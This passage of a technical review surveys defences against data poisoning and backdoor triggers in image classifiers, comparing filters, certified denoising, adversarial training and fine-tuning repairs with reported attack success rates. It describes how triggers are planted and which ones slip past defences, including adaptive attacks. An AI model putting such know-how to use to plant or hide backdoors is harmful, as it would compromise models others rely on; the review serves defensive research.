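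They further argue that filters break down when poisons are common, and independent evidence supports this for the older filters. In *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) poisoned 14% of a small fine-tuning set taken from CIFAR-10, counting only poisons that always worked on undefended networks. With spectral signatures, the Bullseye Polytope attack still succeeded 55% of the time, and accuracy fell to 67%, from about 90% with clean data. With deep k-NN, which removes images whose labels disagree with those of their neighbours, the attack succeeded 66% of the time. A newer filter, EPIC, stopped every attack, but accuracy fell to between 70% and 74% at its mildest settings.

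However, a high poisoning rate does not defeat every filter. De Gaspari and colleagues also built one that worked at this rate. It records the mean and variance of each image's features at several depths of the network, and removes the image if these statistics are closer to the average for another class than to the average for its own. With this filter, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 4.2% of the time and gradient matching 4.0%, and accuracy was practically unchanged.

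The argument from adaptive attacks is harder to answer. An attacker who knows what a filter measures can try to make poisons that score as normal. Geiping and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers did this, but they do not test such attacks against the two filters that beat their method.

### A filter that needs two known poisons

The most recent filter asks for more information in return for better detection. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, assume that an expert has verified 22 images in the CIFAR-10 training set, two clean ones from each class and two poisons. A separate network, trained on CIFAR-100, converts every image into features. The filter then compares each remaining training image with the 22 and calculates

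score = Σ over verified poisons of exp(τ × similarity) ÷ Σ over all 22 images of exp(τ × similarity)

where similarity is the cosine between two sets of features and τ is a scale learned in advance. It removes images that score 0.5 or more. With ten times as many clean examples as poisons, an image must be distinctly closer to the poisons. If τ is 13 and the clean examples are all equally similar to the image, the gap has to be about 0.18. (One of the paper's tables gives τ as 3.5, which would require a gap of 0.65.)

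At a perturbation budget of 16/255, SAGE cut the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 100% to 0% and that of gradient matching from 95% to 5%. On average, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisons and removed fewer than 1,000 images. Clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points for Bullseye Polytope and by 5 points for gradient matching. The removal of images probably did not cause the 5-point loss, because Deep k-NN lost almost as much accuracy in the same experiment after removing only about 225 of the 50,000 images. SAGE takes half an hour to prepare the feature network, which is done once, and four minutes to filter CIFAR-10, compared with four hours for poison immunity.

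SAGE did less well in other tests. Four clean-label backdoors that had worked on 90% to 94% of triggered images still worked on 13% to 46% with SAGE. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only half the poisons, though this was enough to reduce Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 30% to 10%.

Obtaining the two verified poisons is the harder problem. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisons of this type, so finding them takes slow forensic work by someone who already suspects an attack. Han and colleagues did not test what happens if a poison slips into the clean examples. They also did not test an adaptive attacker, who might make the poisons differ so that knowing two of them would reveal little about the rest. Poison immunity needs no verified data and was tested against attackers who knew about it.

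### Denoising with a guarantee

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, remove the perturbations and keep all the images. They add random noise of strength σ to every training image and then clean it with an existing diffusion model, which tends to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise. The developer then trains as usual.

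The guarantee requires many repetitions. The developer makes many noised and cleaned copies of the training set, trains a network on each, and lets the networks vote on a test image. If the winning class would receive a share p of the votes, with p above one half, then no change to the training data smaller than

radius = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, up to a small chance of statistical error. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 small networks to calculate such radii, at 15 seconds each.

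A radius of 0.32 covers very little, because it limits the combined ℓ2 size of the attacker's changes across the whole training set. Changing every pixel value in one CIFAR image by 16 amounts to 3.48. An attack with 500 poisons is far outside the guarantee, and the researchers acknowledge an extremely large gap between what they can certify and what stops attacks in practice.

A single training run on cleaned data often works well. With noise of σ = 0.1, it cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 100% to 0% over 100 trials, while accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%. Models trained from scratch were harder to protect. Witches' Brew's success rate fell from 65% to 9%, but accuracy dropped from 92.3% to 86.5%, a loss of 5.8 points compared with 3.7 for poison immunity. When the attacker had an ℓ2 budget instead, the same noise left Witches' Brew at 54%, and reducing that to 10% required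 more noise, which lowered accuracy to 72.3%. On Tiny ImageNet, σ = 0.1 did not stop Bullseye Polytope at all.

These experiments also cast doubt on ordinary AT. With AT at a budget of 4, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 96% of the time, whereas Geiping and colleagues had measured 5% at a budget of 8. Hong and colleagues suggest that AT may add little to images that are already adversarial. Possibly they also used AT only in the retraining and not for the frozen layers, which matter a great deal. Accuracy stayed at 90.3%, which supports this explanation. Their AT may also have been badly tuned. When they trained from scratch, it reached only 66.5% accuracy, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured 89.77% at a budget of 4/255. Poisoning 1% of the training data should hardly affect accuracy.

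They did not run poison immunity itself because they thought it could overfit to the attack it simulates. The results with gradient matching as a stand-in suggest that overfitting is a smaller problem than they feared, but none of these studies compared the two defences under the same conditions.

### Simulating wrong labels

The same idea can be applied to an attacker who changes only the labels of the training data. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) does this for support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes. An SVM gives each training point a weight λ, and only points with a weight above zero, the support vectors, affect where the boundary lies.

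The method, FLORAL, ranks the training points by λ in each round and flips the labels of a random half of the top-ranked points. It takes one training step on the altered labels, then ranks the points again and applies new flips to the original labels. Flipping the labels that raise the loss most would simulate an attack poorly, because it would pick points far from the decision boundary, where flipped labels are easy to recognise as errors.

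Poison immunity restores the true labels before it updates the network, but FLORAL trains on the flipped ones. This can help because an SVM gives its highest weights to points on the wrong side of the boundary, where mislabelled points often end up. If an attacker has flipped such a label, flipping it again corrects it. Bal and colleagues report that FLORAL corrected 25% to 35% of the poisoned labels this way.

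They tested it on Moon, an artificial dataset of 2,000 points in two interlocking crescents. The table gives accuracy in percent at the end of training, measured against correct labels.

| Labels flipped | FLORAL | SVM | Neural network | Neural network with AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6 | 96.8 | 96.0 | 96.4 |
| 5% | 96.6 | 95.7 | 92.6 | 93.7 |
| 10% | 90.7 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 85.3 |
| 15% | 91.7 | 82.3 | 82.6 | 87.1 |
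| 20% | 86.5 | 77.1 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| 25% | 76.8 | 71.7 | 64.7 | 65.5 |

FLORAL is almost as accurate as a plain SVM on clean data and more than 9 points more accurate when 15% or 20% of the labels are wrong. Ordinary adversarial training, which perturbs the inputs, also helps at those two rates but makes little difference at 10% or 25%.

The gain was much smaller on real data. Bal and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and flipped 40% of the training labels. RoBERTa alone finished at 77.2% accuracy, and replacing its final layer with FLORAL raised this to 86.4%. But a plain SVM in the same position reached 85.8%, so adversarial training accounted for only 0.6 points of the 9.2-point improvement.

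## Adversarial training against backdoor triggers

Ordinary adversarial training (AT) does not simulate any particular poisoning attack, but a network trained to ignore small changes to its input might also ignore a backdoor trigger. Published results range from AT making backdoors much more effective to AT stopping them almost completely.

### Stickers that networks learn more readily

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, added a small sticker to the bottom-right corner of training images from one class without changing their labels. The sticker covered 3×3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits) and 21×21 pixels on ImageNet. They altered 5% of all training images, which is about half of the chosen class on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They then trained one network normally and another with adversarial training. With pixel values scaled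 from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other two datasets. Results are given as percentages.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1 | 0 | 17.2 |
| MNIST | AT | 98.8 | 93.4 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0 | 0 | 64.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | AT | 79.3 | 48.9 | 99.9 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
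| ImageNet | AT | 55.5 | 18.4 | 65.4 |

Adversarial training made the backdoor more effective on every dataset, and it helped weak attacks most. With only 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, attack success rose from 15.2% to 88.9%. With 5% poisoned but a single-pixel trigger, it rose from 31.1% to 69.8%.

Weng and colleagues argue that this happens because AT makes a network depend more on robust features, which small changes cannot remove, and the sticker is one of them. This matters particularly in a clean-label attack, where a normally trained network can classify the poisoned picture without the sticker. AT makes the pictured object harder to recognise, so the sticker becomes more useful.

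The simplified task that Zhang and colleagues used to compare SAM with AT can show the size of this effect. Suppose its one sturdy feature is the trigger, which matches the label in 90% of training images. With the same numbers as before, ordinary training gives the trigger a weight of about 11 and AT gives it about 55. The 400 fragile features together contribute 40 towards the correct class on average, with a standard deviation of 20. If an attacker sets the trigger against the true class, the average total falls to 29 after ordinary training, and the classifier is wrong 7% of the time. After AT, the average total falls to −15, and the classifier is wrong 77% of the time.

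There is less direct evidence for the explanation in real networks. Weng and colleagues plotted which pixels most affected a network's output for an ImageNet picture, and the adversarially trained network's plot followed the visible objects more closely. One NeurIPS reviewer objected that the explanation rested on a single image. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer (2020) preferred a narrower claim, that robust networks use different features and therefore pick up triggers that consistently accompany one class.

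Two of the paper's own results also fit the explanation poorly. When Weng and colleagues added denoising layers to the CIFAR-10 network without using AT, robust accuracy stayed at 0% but attack success rose from 64.1% to 99.6%, so attack success can rise sharply without a gain in robustness. They also tried a trigger that removes the blue from a small region of the image. They describe it as non-robust, yet AT raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%.

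### Filters and repairs after AT

Adversarial training may also change how well other backdoor defences work. Weng and colleagues applied the spectral signatures filter to the features of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. When the attacker had poisoned 5% of the dataset, 50.1% of the images the filter removed were poisoned. When the attacker had poisoned 1%, 10.6% were. Poisoned images made up about half of the attacker's target class in the first case and a tenth in the second, so the filter did no better than removing images from that class at random.

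Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs likely triggers from a trained network and then retrains the network to ignore them, worked better after adversarial training (AT). For a complicated watermark on CIFAR-10, it cut attack success from 92.7% to 1.2% in the AT network, but only from 99.7% to 39.3% in a normally trained one. The attacker relabelled images in the tests with ordinary training but not in those with AT, so some of the difference may come from the attack. Still, the result suggests that a developer who needs AT against test-time attacks should follow it with a repair step.

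### A trigger that AT can draw

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, found the opposite on MNIST. Their trigger was an "X" in the top-left corner that changed no pixel by more than 0.3, the same limit used in adversarial training. They added the X to pictures of other digits and labelled them as the target digit. The table gives percentages for target digit 0. Robust training error is the share of training images that PGD can make the network misclassify.

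| Share of training set poisoned | 0 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, ordinary training | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Attack success, AT | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Clean test error, ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Clean test error, AT | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Robust training error, AT | 9 | 13 | 24 | 27 | 41 |

The backdoor always worked after ordinary training, but after adversarial training it succeeded at most 6% of the time for any of the ten target digits. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 1 or 2 points at poisoning rates up to 20%, and by 5 points at 30%.

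Adversarial training works here because its inner attack can add the X. If the network learned to associate an X with a 0, the inner attack would add an X to clean pictures of sevens, and the loss on them would rise. The network can avoid this only by ignoring the X. It then classifies a seven with an X as a seven, which counts as an error because the attacker labelled that picture "0".

These errors are also a sign that the data has been poisoned. A seven with an X and an ordinary seven are within the perturbation budget of each other but have different labels, so no network can be robustly correct on both. If the network gets every poisoned image wrong and still errs on 9% of the clean ones, its robust training error should be 14%, 23%, 27% and 36% at the four poisoning rates. The measured values are close to these, except at the highest rate. Under ordinary training, the network learns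 the false labels and its training error stays at 1%, so the error doesn't reveal the poisoning.

Manoj and Blum prove a general version, assuming that the developer knows which changes the attacker may make, has enough data and can find the model with the lowest robust training error. If that error is low, the model resists the backdoor, and if it is high, the developer can reject the data or inspect them by hand. They also show that, under similar assumptions, an algorithm for learning a backdoor-resistant classifier can be turned into one that filters out the poisoned images, and vice versa.

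In practice, nobody can guarantee finding the lowest robust error for a neural network, and the developer has to know what error to expect from clean data to notice a rise. Manoj and Blum chose MNIST partly because AT reaches a low robust error there. Even so, poisoning 5% of the data raised that error by only 4 points, and their estimates, based on samples of 5,000 images, were uncertain by about 2 points. A small rise would be harder to notice on CIFAR-10, where Weng and colleagues' AT network misclassified half of the perturbed test images.

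### Changing what AT may alter

The two results are hard to compare because the triggers, labels and poisoning rates all differ. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) provides a more useful comparison because it tests several types of AT on the same triggers. These include ordinary ℓ∞ AT and spatial AT, which shifts pixel positions slightly instead of changing pixel values directly.

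The experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with two main kinds of trigger, a 3×3 checkerboard patch and a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended into the whole photograph. The table gives percentages and includes random changes that lower clean accuracy about as much as the matching form of adversarial training.

| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | Ordinary | 94.8 | 100 |
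| Checkerboard | ℓ∞ AT, 12/255 | about 80 | 100 |
| Checkerboard | ℓ∞ AT, 16/255 | about 70 | near 0 |
| Checkerboard | Spatial AT | 84.2 | 3.0 |
| Checkerboard | Random shifts | 83.7 | 45.0 |
| Hello Kitty | Ordinary | 94.5 | 98.5 |
| Hello Kitty | ℓ∞ AT, 4/255 | 87.2 | 4.6 |
| Hello Kitty | Random noise | 86.9 | 56.9 |

Spatial AT stopped the patch but lowered clean accuracy by about 11 points, and ℓ∞ AT stopped the blended picture but lowered it by 7. Spatial AT left the blended picture with a success rate of about 80%, while ℓ∞ AT stopped the patch only at a budget that lowered clean accuracy to about 70%. The same pattern held for a patch attack that places marks in all four corners. WaNet, an attack that bends the whole image slightly, failed against every type of AT.

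Because a developer does not know which trigger to expect, Gao and colleagues combined the two. Their composite AT shifts pixels and changes their values by up to 2/255. They compared it with neural attention distillation (NAD), which repairs a trained network using a small clean dataset, and anti-backdoor learning (ABL), which tries to identify the poisoned images during training and unlearn them. The table shows averages over seven attacks, in percent.

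| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attack success | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 97.2 | 75.9 | 97.9 |
| Composite AT | 81.6 | 2.4 | 56.2 | 5.5 |
| NAD | 88.2 | 7.8 | 61.8 | 20.8 |
| ABL | 80.5 | 61.2 | 64.3 | 45.1 |

Composite AT gives the best average protection but loses 13 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. Its protection is also uneven on CIFAR-100, where attacks using a blended random pattern still succeed 22.9% of the time. A developer with some trustworthy images might prefer NAD on CIFAR-10, where it loses half as much accuracy as Composite AT and still stops most attacks.

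In the 2023 journal version, Gao and colleagues recovered 1 or 2 points of clean accuracy by mixing a little random perturbation into the adversarial one. This hardly affected protection when the random part had a weight of 10%, but at 40%, AT no longer stopped most of the backdoors. They found the same division between patches and whole-image triggers on ten classes of ImageNet. In their tests, CutMix, the same method as Geiping and colleagues' best patch defence, weakened clean-label patches but did poorly when the attacker relabelled the images. Composite AT only partly suppressed a patch backdoor when the attacker had poisoned 5% or 10% of the data.

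### Does the trigger have to fit?

A simple rule would reconcile most of these results: AT removes triggers that fit inside its perturbation set (the changes it is allowed to make to an image) and may strengthen a network's reliance on other triggers. On MNIST, a white sticker on the black background changes pixels from 0 to 1. With a budget of 0.3, AT can dim the sticker to 0.7 or draw a faint one of 0.3 on a clean image. A network that reacts only to corner pixels brighter than 0.5 still matches the training label in both cases, so AT does not train it to ignore the sticker. AT can erase the faint X completely or copy it exactly, which leaves no such gap in brightness for the network to use.

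The rule also explains the missing blue. Removing blue from a bright region can change a pixel value by more than 100, far outside a budget of 8, even though a person may barely notice it. Whether a trigger is robust or fragile therefore depends on the budget, and how it looks to people is a poor guide. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* that resistance to small perturbations does little to remove backdoors, because a trigger only has to leave a person's classification of the image unchanged and can therefore alter the image much more than test-time attacks usually do.

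Adversarial training (AT) can measurably strengthen a backdoor only if the backdoor succeeds less than 100% of the time after ordinary training. Weng and colleagues' clean-label stickers worked on 4% to 64% of images after ordinary training, so AT could raise the rate. Manoj and Blum's relabelled triggers already worked every time, so no training method could have raised their success rate.

Spatial AT can work against a trigger that does not fit inside its perturbation set. Shifting pixels by a small distance cannot add a checkerboard to a photograph, but it can distort one that is already there, and Gao and colleagues suggest that this is why spatial AT works. The inner attack distorts the patch on poisoned images because that raises the loss, and the network can then no longer rely on the patch. Small, finely patterned patches are probably easier to distort this way than large plain shapes.

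The blended picture is another exception. In the journal version its opacity is 10%, so it can change a pixel value by up to 25 on the 0–255 scale, yet AT with a budget of 4 stopped it. AT with a budget smaller than the attacker's also stopped some availability attacks.

*Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) suggests a possible reason. Niu and colleagues perturbed clean images to make backdoored CIFAR-10 networks misclassify them, without targeting a particular class. The networks assigned most of the perturbed images to the attacker's class, and the images produced features similar to those of triggered images. A small perturbation can therefore activate a backdoor without reproducing the trigger's pixels. Training on such images with their correct labels breaks the link between those features and the attacker's class.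 However, Niu and colleagues use this method to repair networks that have already been trained, and they maintain that adversarial training on the poisoned data does not stop backdoors.

The evidence on large budgets is inconsistent. Gao and colleagues criticise Weng and colleagues for ignoring the budget, because Gao's patch attack failed at 16/255. But Weng and colleagues had tested that budget in their supplement, and their sticker still worked on 100% of CIFAR-10 images, while clean accuracy fell to 62.8%. They had poisoned 5% of the data, ten times the rate in Gao's main patch experiment, which may explain the difference. Whether the trigger fits within the budget does not explain it, because a black-and-white checkerboard changes most pixels by far more than 16/255.

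An attacker who knows the rule could choose a trigger that the defender's AT can neither reproduce nor disrupt. Gao and colleagues tested an adaptive attack, but it kept the trigger fixed and optimised faint changes to 1% of the training images. It succeeded at most 2.8% of the time against ℓ∞ AT, which is weak evidence of safety because the same attack never exceeded 49% against ordinary training. They did not test it on composite AT, where a colour change would be an obvious trigger to try.

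### Theory on trigger strength and trade-offs

Choosing a very conspicuous trigger may have a cost for the attacker. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, study an attacker who can make the trigger as strong as they like in the training data but has to use a fixed strength at test time, for example because a sticker on a road sign can only be so large. For a linear classifier trained with squared loss, and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, the weight that the classifier gives to the trigger is approximately proportional to

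α / (B + Cα²)

where α is the trigger's strength in training, and B and C depend on the data, the poisoning rate and the penalty on large weights. If B and C both equal 1, this is 0.40 at a strength of 0.5, peaks at 0.50 when the strength is 1, and falls to 0.19 at a strength of 5. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned images so easy to classify that a small weight is enough, and a small weight then has little effect on the weaker trigger at test time.

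Flynn and colleagues observed the same peak in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, with 5% of the data poisoned. Clean accuracy also rose as the training trigger became stronger. Because of this peak, an attacker who exaggerates the trigger to put it beyond AT's budget might make it less effective at test time. However, these experiments used ordinary training, so they do not show whether the peak moves or disappears under AT.

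The same paper proves that, for squared loss, the most damaging trigger lies in the direction in which natural images vary least, because the classifier has little other information there. This agrees with Manoj and Blum's theorem that a backdoor is possible exactly when a model has enough spare capacity to learn an arbitrary label for triggered inputs without changing its answers on natural ones. Both conditions are likely to hold in places like the corner of an MNIST image, which is nearly always black.

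Formal results also give reason to doubt that robustness and backdoor resistance must always conflict. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) study watermarks, which are backdoors that owners plant to prove that a model is theirs. They prove that every learning task in their framework allows at least one of three things: such a watermark, a defence against adversarial inputs, or an attack that fools every defender with comparable resources. Some simple tasks allow both a watermark and a defence. These results concern what some algorithm could achieve and do not predict how AT will affect a particular trigger.

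## Removing a backdoor by fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation

A developer with some trustworthy images can train normally and repair the finished network afterwards, as in neural attention distillation. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) uses SAM for the repair. Its method, FT-SAM, trains a backdoored network further (fine-tunes it) on a small set of clean images, which in the main experiments is 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The defender needs neither the poisoned data nor any knowledge of the trigger. SAM is applied only to clean images here, whereas a developer who uses it from the start runs it on the poisoned data.

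### Why ordinary fine-tuning stalls

Clean images contain no trigger, so the loss on them does not measure the backdoor. Fine-tuning on clean images can remove the backdoor only as a side effect of moving the weights, and it hardly moves them because the network already fits such images well. If the network gives the correct class a probability p, backpropagation for that image starts from an error of 1 − p. At p = 0.999 the error is 0.001, 500 times smaller than at p = 0.5.

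Zhu and colleagues checked this on a PreActResNet-18 that had learned the Blended backdoor, a faint Hello Kitty picture mixed into 10% of the CIFAR-10 images. After 100 passes through the clean set, the backdoor still worked on 82.22% of triggered images, down from 97.71%. The weights of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer had barely changed in size. The gradients were tiny for all of these neurons, and no larger for those whose responses to clean and triggered images differed most.

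Those neurons also tended to have unusually large weights. Zhu and colleagues used this correlation to target the backdoor without knowing the trigger, by perturbing large weights more than small ones.

### The scaled update

FT-SAM changes only the first step of SAM, the climb, by measuring the distance ρ relative to the size of each weight. With g for the gradient of the clean loss and T for a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values |w₁|, |w₂| and so on, the climb is

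v = ρ T²g / ‖Tg‖

and the update, as in ordinary SAM, is

w ← w − η ∇L(w + v)

where η is the learning rate. Suppose two weights are 3 and 1, both have a gradient of 0.001, and ρ is 0.1. Then v is about 0.28 for the large weight and 0.03 for the small one, a ratio of nine to one. Ordinary SAM would move each by 0.07. If both gradients were ten times smaller, v would be exactly the same, because the formula divides by the gradient's length. The climb therefore does not stall when the network fits the clean images well. It takes the network to a point where it fits them less well, and the gradient there is large enough to change the weights.

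Zhu and colleagues set ρ to 2 on CIFAR-10. This value isn't directly comparable with the default of 0.05 for ordinary SAM because the units differ. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and an ascent step of this length spread evenly over them would change each by about 0.06% of its value. In practice, the formula concentrates the change on large weights with large gradients. After fine-tuning, the weights of nearly all neurons had shrunk, most of all in the neurons with the largest weights.

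### Ten attacks on CIFAR-10

In the main comparison, the attacker poisoned 10% of the training data and the defender had 2,500 clean images. The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success, both in percent.

| Attack | Before defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (white square), one target class | 91.82 / 93.79 | 90.29 / 1.70 | 92.21 / 1.63 |
| BadNets, every class a target | 91.89 / 74.42 | 91.07 / 1.16 | 91.87 / 1.03 |
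| Blended (faint picture) | 93.44 / 97.71 | 92.48 / 82.22 | 92.44 / 4.91 |
| Input-aware (trigger varies by image) | 94.03 / 98.35 | 93.00 / 65.85 | 93.76 / 1.07 |
| CLA (clean-label) | 84.55 / 99.93 | 90.38 / 10.76 | 90.72 / 3.52 |
| LF (low-frequency pattern) | 93.01 / 99.06 | 92.37 / 93.89 | 91.07 / 3.81 |
| SIG (faint waves, clean-label) | 84.49 / 97.87 | 90.47 / 5.74 | 91.16 / 0.80 |
| SSBA (hidden, varies by image) | 92.88 / 97.07 | 92.47 / 90.04 | 92.12 / 2.80 |
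| Trojan | 93.47 / 99.99 | 92.59 / 35.50 | 92.75 / 4.12 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 92.80 / 98.90 | 93.14 / 1.26 | 92.87 / 0.96 |
| Average | 91.24 / 95.71 | 91.83 / 38.81 | 92.10 / 2.47 |

Ordinary fine-tuning stops about half of these attacks but does almost nothing against Blended, LF and SSBA. FT-SAM brings every attack's success rate below 5%. Both methods stop WaNet, which defeated every type of adversarial training that Gao and colleagues tried.

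On average, FT-SAM seems to raise clean accuracy by 0.9 points, but ordinary fine-tuning raises it by 0.6, so little of the gain is due to SAM. The whole gain comes from the two clean-label attacks, CLA and SIG. Poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 without changing labels means altering every image in the target class. The network is then never trained on an unaltered image of that class, which probably explains why its accuracy starts about 8 points lower than under the other attacks. Any training on clean images repairs this damage. Over the other eight attacks, average accuracy falls from 92.9% to 92.4% with FT-SAM and to 92.2% with ordinary fine-tuning.

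A second experiment with 5% of the data poisoned supports this reading. At that rate, half of the target class was still clean, and CLA and SIG did no visible harm to accuracy. Average accuracy fell instead of rising, from 93.04% to 92.65% with FT-SAM and to 92.64% with ordinary fine-tuning. Attack success fell from 92.63% to 3.91% with FT-SAM and to 64.24% with ordinary fine-tuning.

Among the other repairs in the main comparison, neural attention distillation left attack success at 23.69%. I-BAU resembles adversarial training in that it fine-tunes the network against perturbations that work on many images at once. It left attack success at 5.73% but lowered accuracy to 88.19%.

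Most of the effect comes from SAM, and a small part comes from the scaling. With an unscaled climb of 0.5, average attack success was 4.19% and accuracy was 91.01%. Scaling made the largest difference against the Trojan attack, where the backdoor still worked on 14.02% of images without it.

Zhu and colleagues also tried shrinking the weights more directly, by adding a penalty on large weights to ordinary fine-tuning. On six of the attacks, a moderate penalty cut average attack success to 6.5%, compared with 61.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 3.1% for FT-SAM. This is good evidence that much of FT-SAM's effect comes from shrinking the weights. But the moderate penalty lowered accuracy by 2.5 points more than FT-SAM did, and a penalty five times as strong lowered it to between 28% and 49%.

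### Other datasets, radii and clean sets

The next table gives averages in the same format for two more datasets and a second network. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Dataset and network | Before defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, PreActResNet-18 | 97.35 / 97.71 | 98.09 / 62.43 | 97.02 / 0.57 |
| Tiny ImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | 56.35 / 89.64 | 55.75 / 41.76 | 52.18 / 1.16 |
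| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-19 | 50.98 / 81.65 | 51.64 / 52.19 | 50.68 / 1.49 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 87.90 / 87.42 | 89.60 / 16.35 | 89.22 / 2.83 |

FT-SAM removes the backdoors in all four settings, but on Tiny ImageNet it lowers the PreActResNet-18's accuracy by 4.2 points. Zhu and colleagues call this drop slight, although ordinary fine-tuning lowers accuracy by only 0.6 points.

The radius ρ was 8 for the PreActResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB, and 6 for VGG-19 on every dataset. The researchers also varied it from 1 to 8 on CIFAR-10 against four difficult attacks. A wide range of values worked, though small ones could leave part of a backdoor in place. A real defender has no triggered images, so they cannot check whether the backdoor is gone and can only monitor clean accuracy. A cautious defender would therefore raise ρ until clean accuracy began to fall.

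Reducing the clean set hurts accuracy more than protection. These are averages over the ten CIFAR-10 attacks, again with clean accuracy first.

| Clean images | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2 / 33.3 | 92.5 / 2.3 |
| 2,500 | 91.8 / 38.8 | 92.1 / 2.5 |
| 500 | 91.1 / 48.3 | 90.4 / 2.2 |

### Do backdoored networks sit in sharper minima?

Zhu and colleagues explain their method mainly through large weights. In *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023) proposed that a backdoor leaves a network in a sharp minimum, and that moving it to a flatter one removes the backdoor. If so, SAM would be a natural remedy. They measured sharpness with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction and corresponds to h in the one-weight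 example.

Before repair, this eigenvalue was between 564 and 716 for four backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows the network with the Blended backdoor after several kinds of fine-tuning on about 500 clean images.

| Fine-tuning | Largest eigenvalue | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 715.5 | 100 | 94.11 |
| Last layer only, SGD | 541.7 | 97.29 | 93.48 |
| Whole network, SGD | 4.65 | 4.77 | 87.61 |
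| Last layer only, natural gradient | 2.43 | 0.38 | 91.17 |

The last row is the method that the 2023 paper proposes. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F,

w ← w − η F⁻¹∇L(w)

where F is built from the gradients of the log-probability of the correct class and approximates the curvature of the loss. The method therefore takes longer steps in flat directions and shorter ones in steep directions. Karim and colleagues argue that this helps it to leave a poor minimum when only one layer can change.

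Their second method appears in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024). It penalises sharpness directly by minimising

L(w) + a Tr(F) + (b/2) Σ F̄ᵢ (wᵢ − w̄ᵢ)²

The constants are a and b, and the trace Tr(F) replaces the total curvature, which would take too long to compute at every step. In the last term, w̄ is the set of weights before repair and F̄ᵢ measures how much weight i matters for clean images, so the term penalises changes that would harm clean accuracy. A fast version splits each layer's weight matrix into fixed directions and adjusts only their strengths. For a layer with 819,200 weights, this leaves 256 numbers to train. It repairs a CIFAR-10 network in about 21 seconds, roughly a fifth of the time FT-SAM takes.

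The evidence that sharpness and backdoors occur together is weaker than two papers might suggest, because their measurements should not count as independent. Both papers report the same curvature for the backdoored networks. For the four attacks they share, they also report the same curvature and attack success after repair, to the last digit, although the repair methods differ.

The 2023 paper and the 2024 appendix also differ on which data the curvature figures come from. The paper describes the loss as computed on the clean training set, while the appendix includes triggered images with their true labels. A backdoored network confidently assigns a dog image containing the trigger to the attacker's class, so its loss is high when the label is "dog", and its weights are not at a minimum for such images. A small change to the weights that encode the trigger could then alter the loss sharply.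 Measured this way, high curvature may be little more than another sign that the backdoor works, and any successful repair could reduce it. High curvature on clean images alone would be more interesting, since it would mean that the backdoor had changed how the network handles them.

The 2024 paper supports its account with a theorem, but the key step of the proof is an informal argument that a few weights encode the backdoor and that changing them slightly switches it off. This claim is close to what the theorem is meant to explain. The theorem also compares upper limits on curvature, but a network with a higher limit need not have higher curvature at the point where training ends.

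When Karim and colleagues left out the Tr(F) penalty, which was supposed to cause the repair, average attack success over eight attacks rose only from 1.5% to 4.6%. Nearly all of the repair therefore happened without the penalty, though fine-tuning might have flattened the loss anyway.

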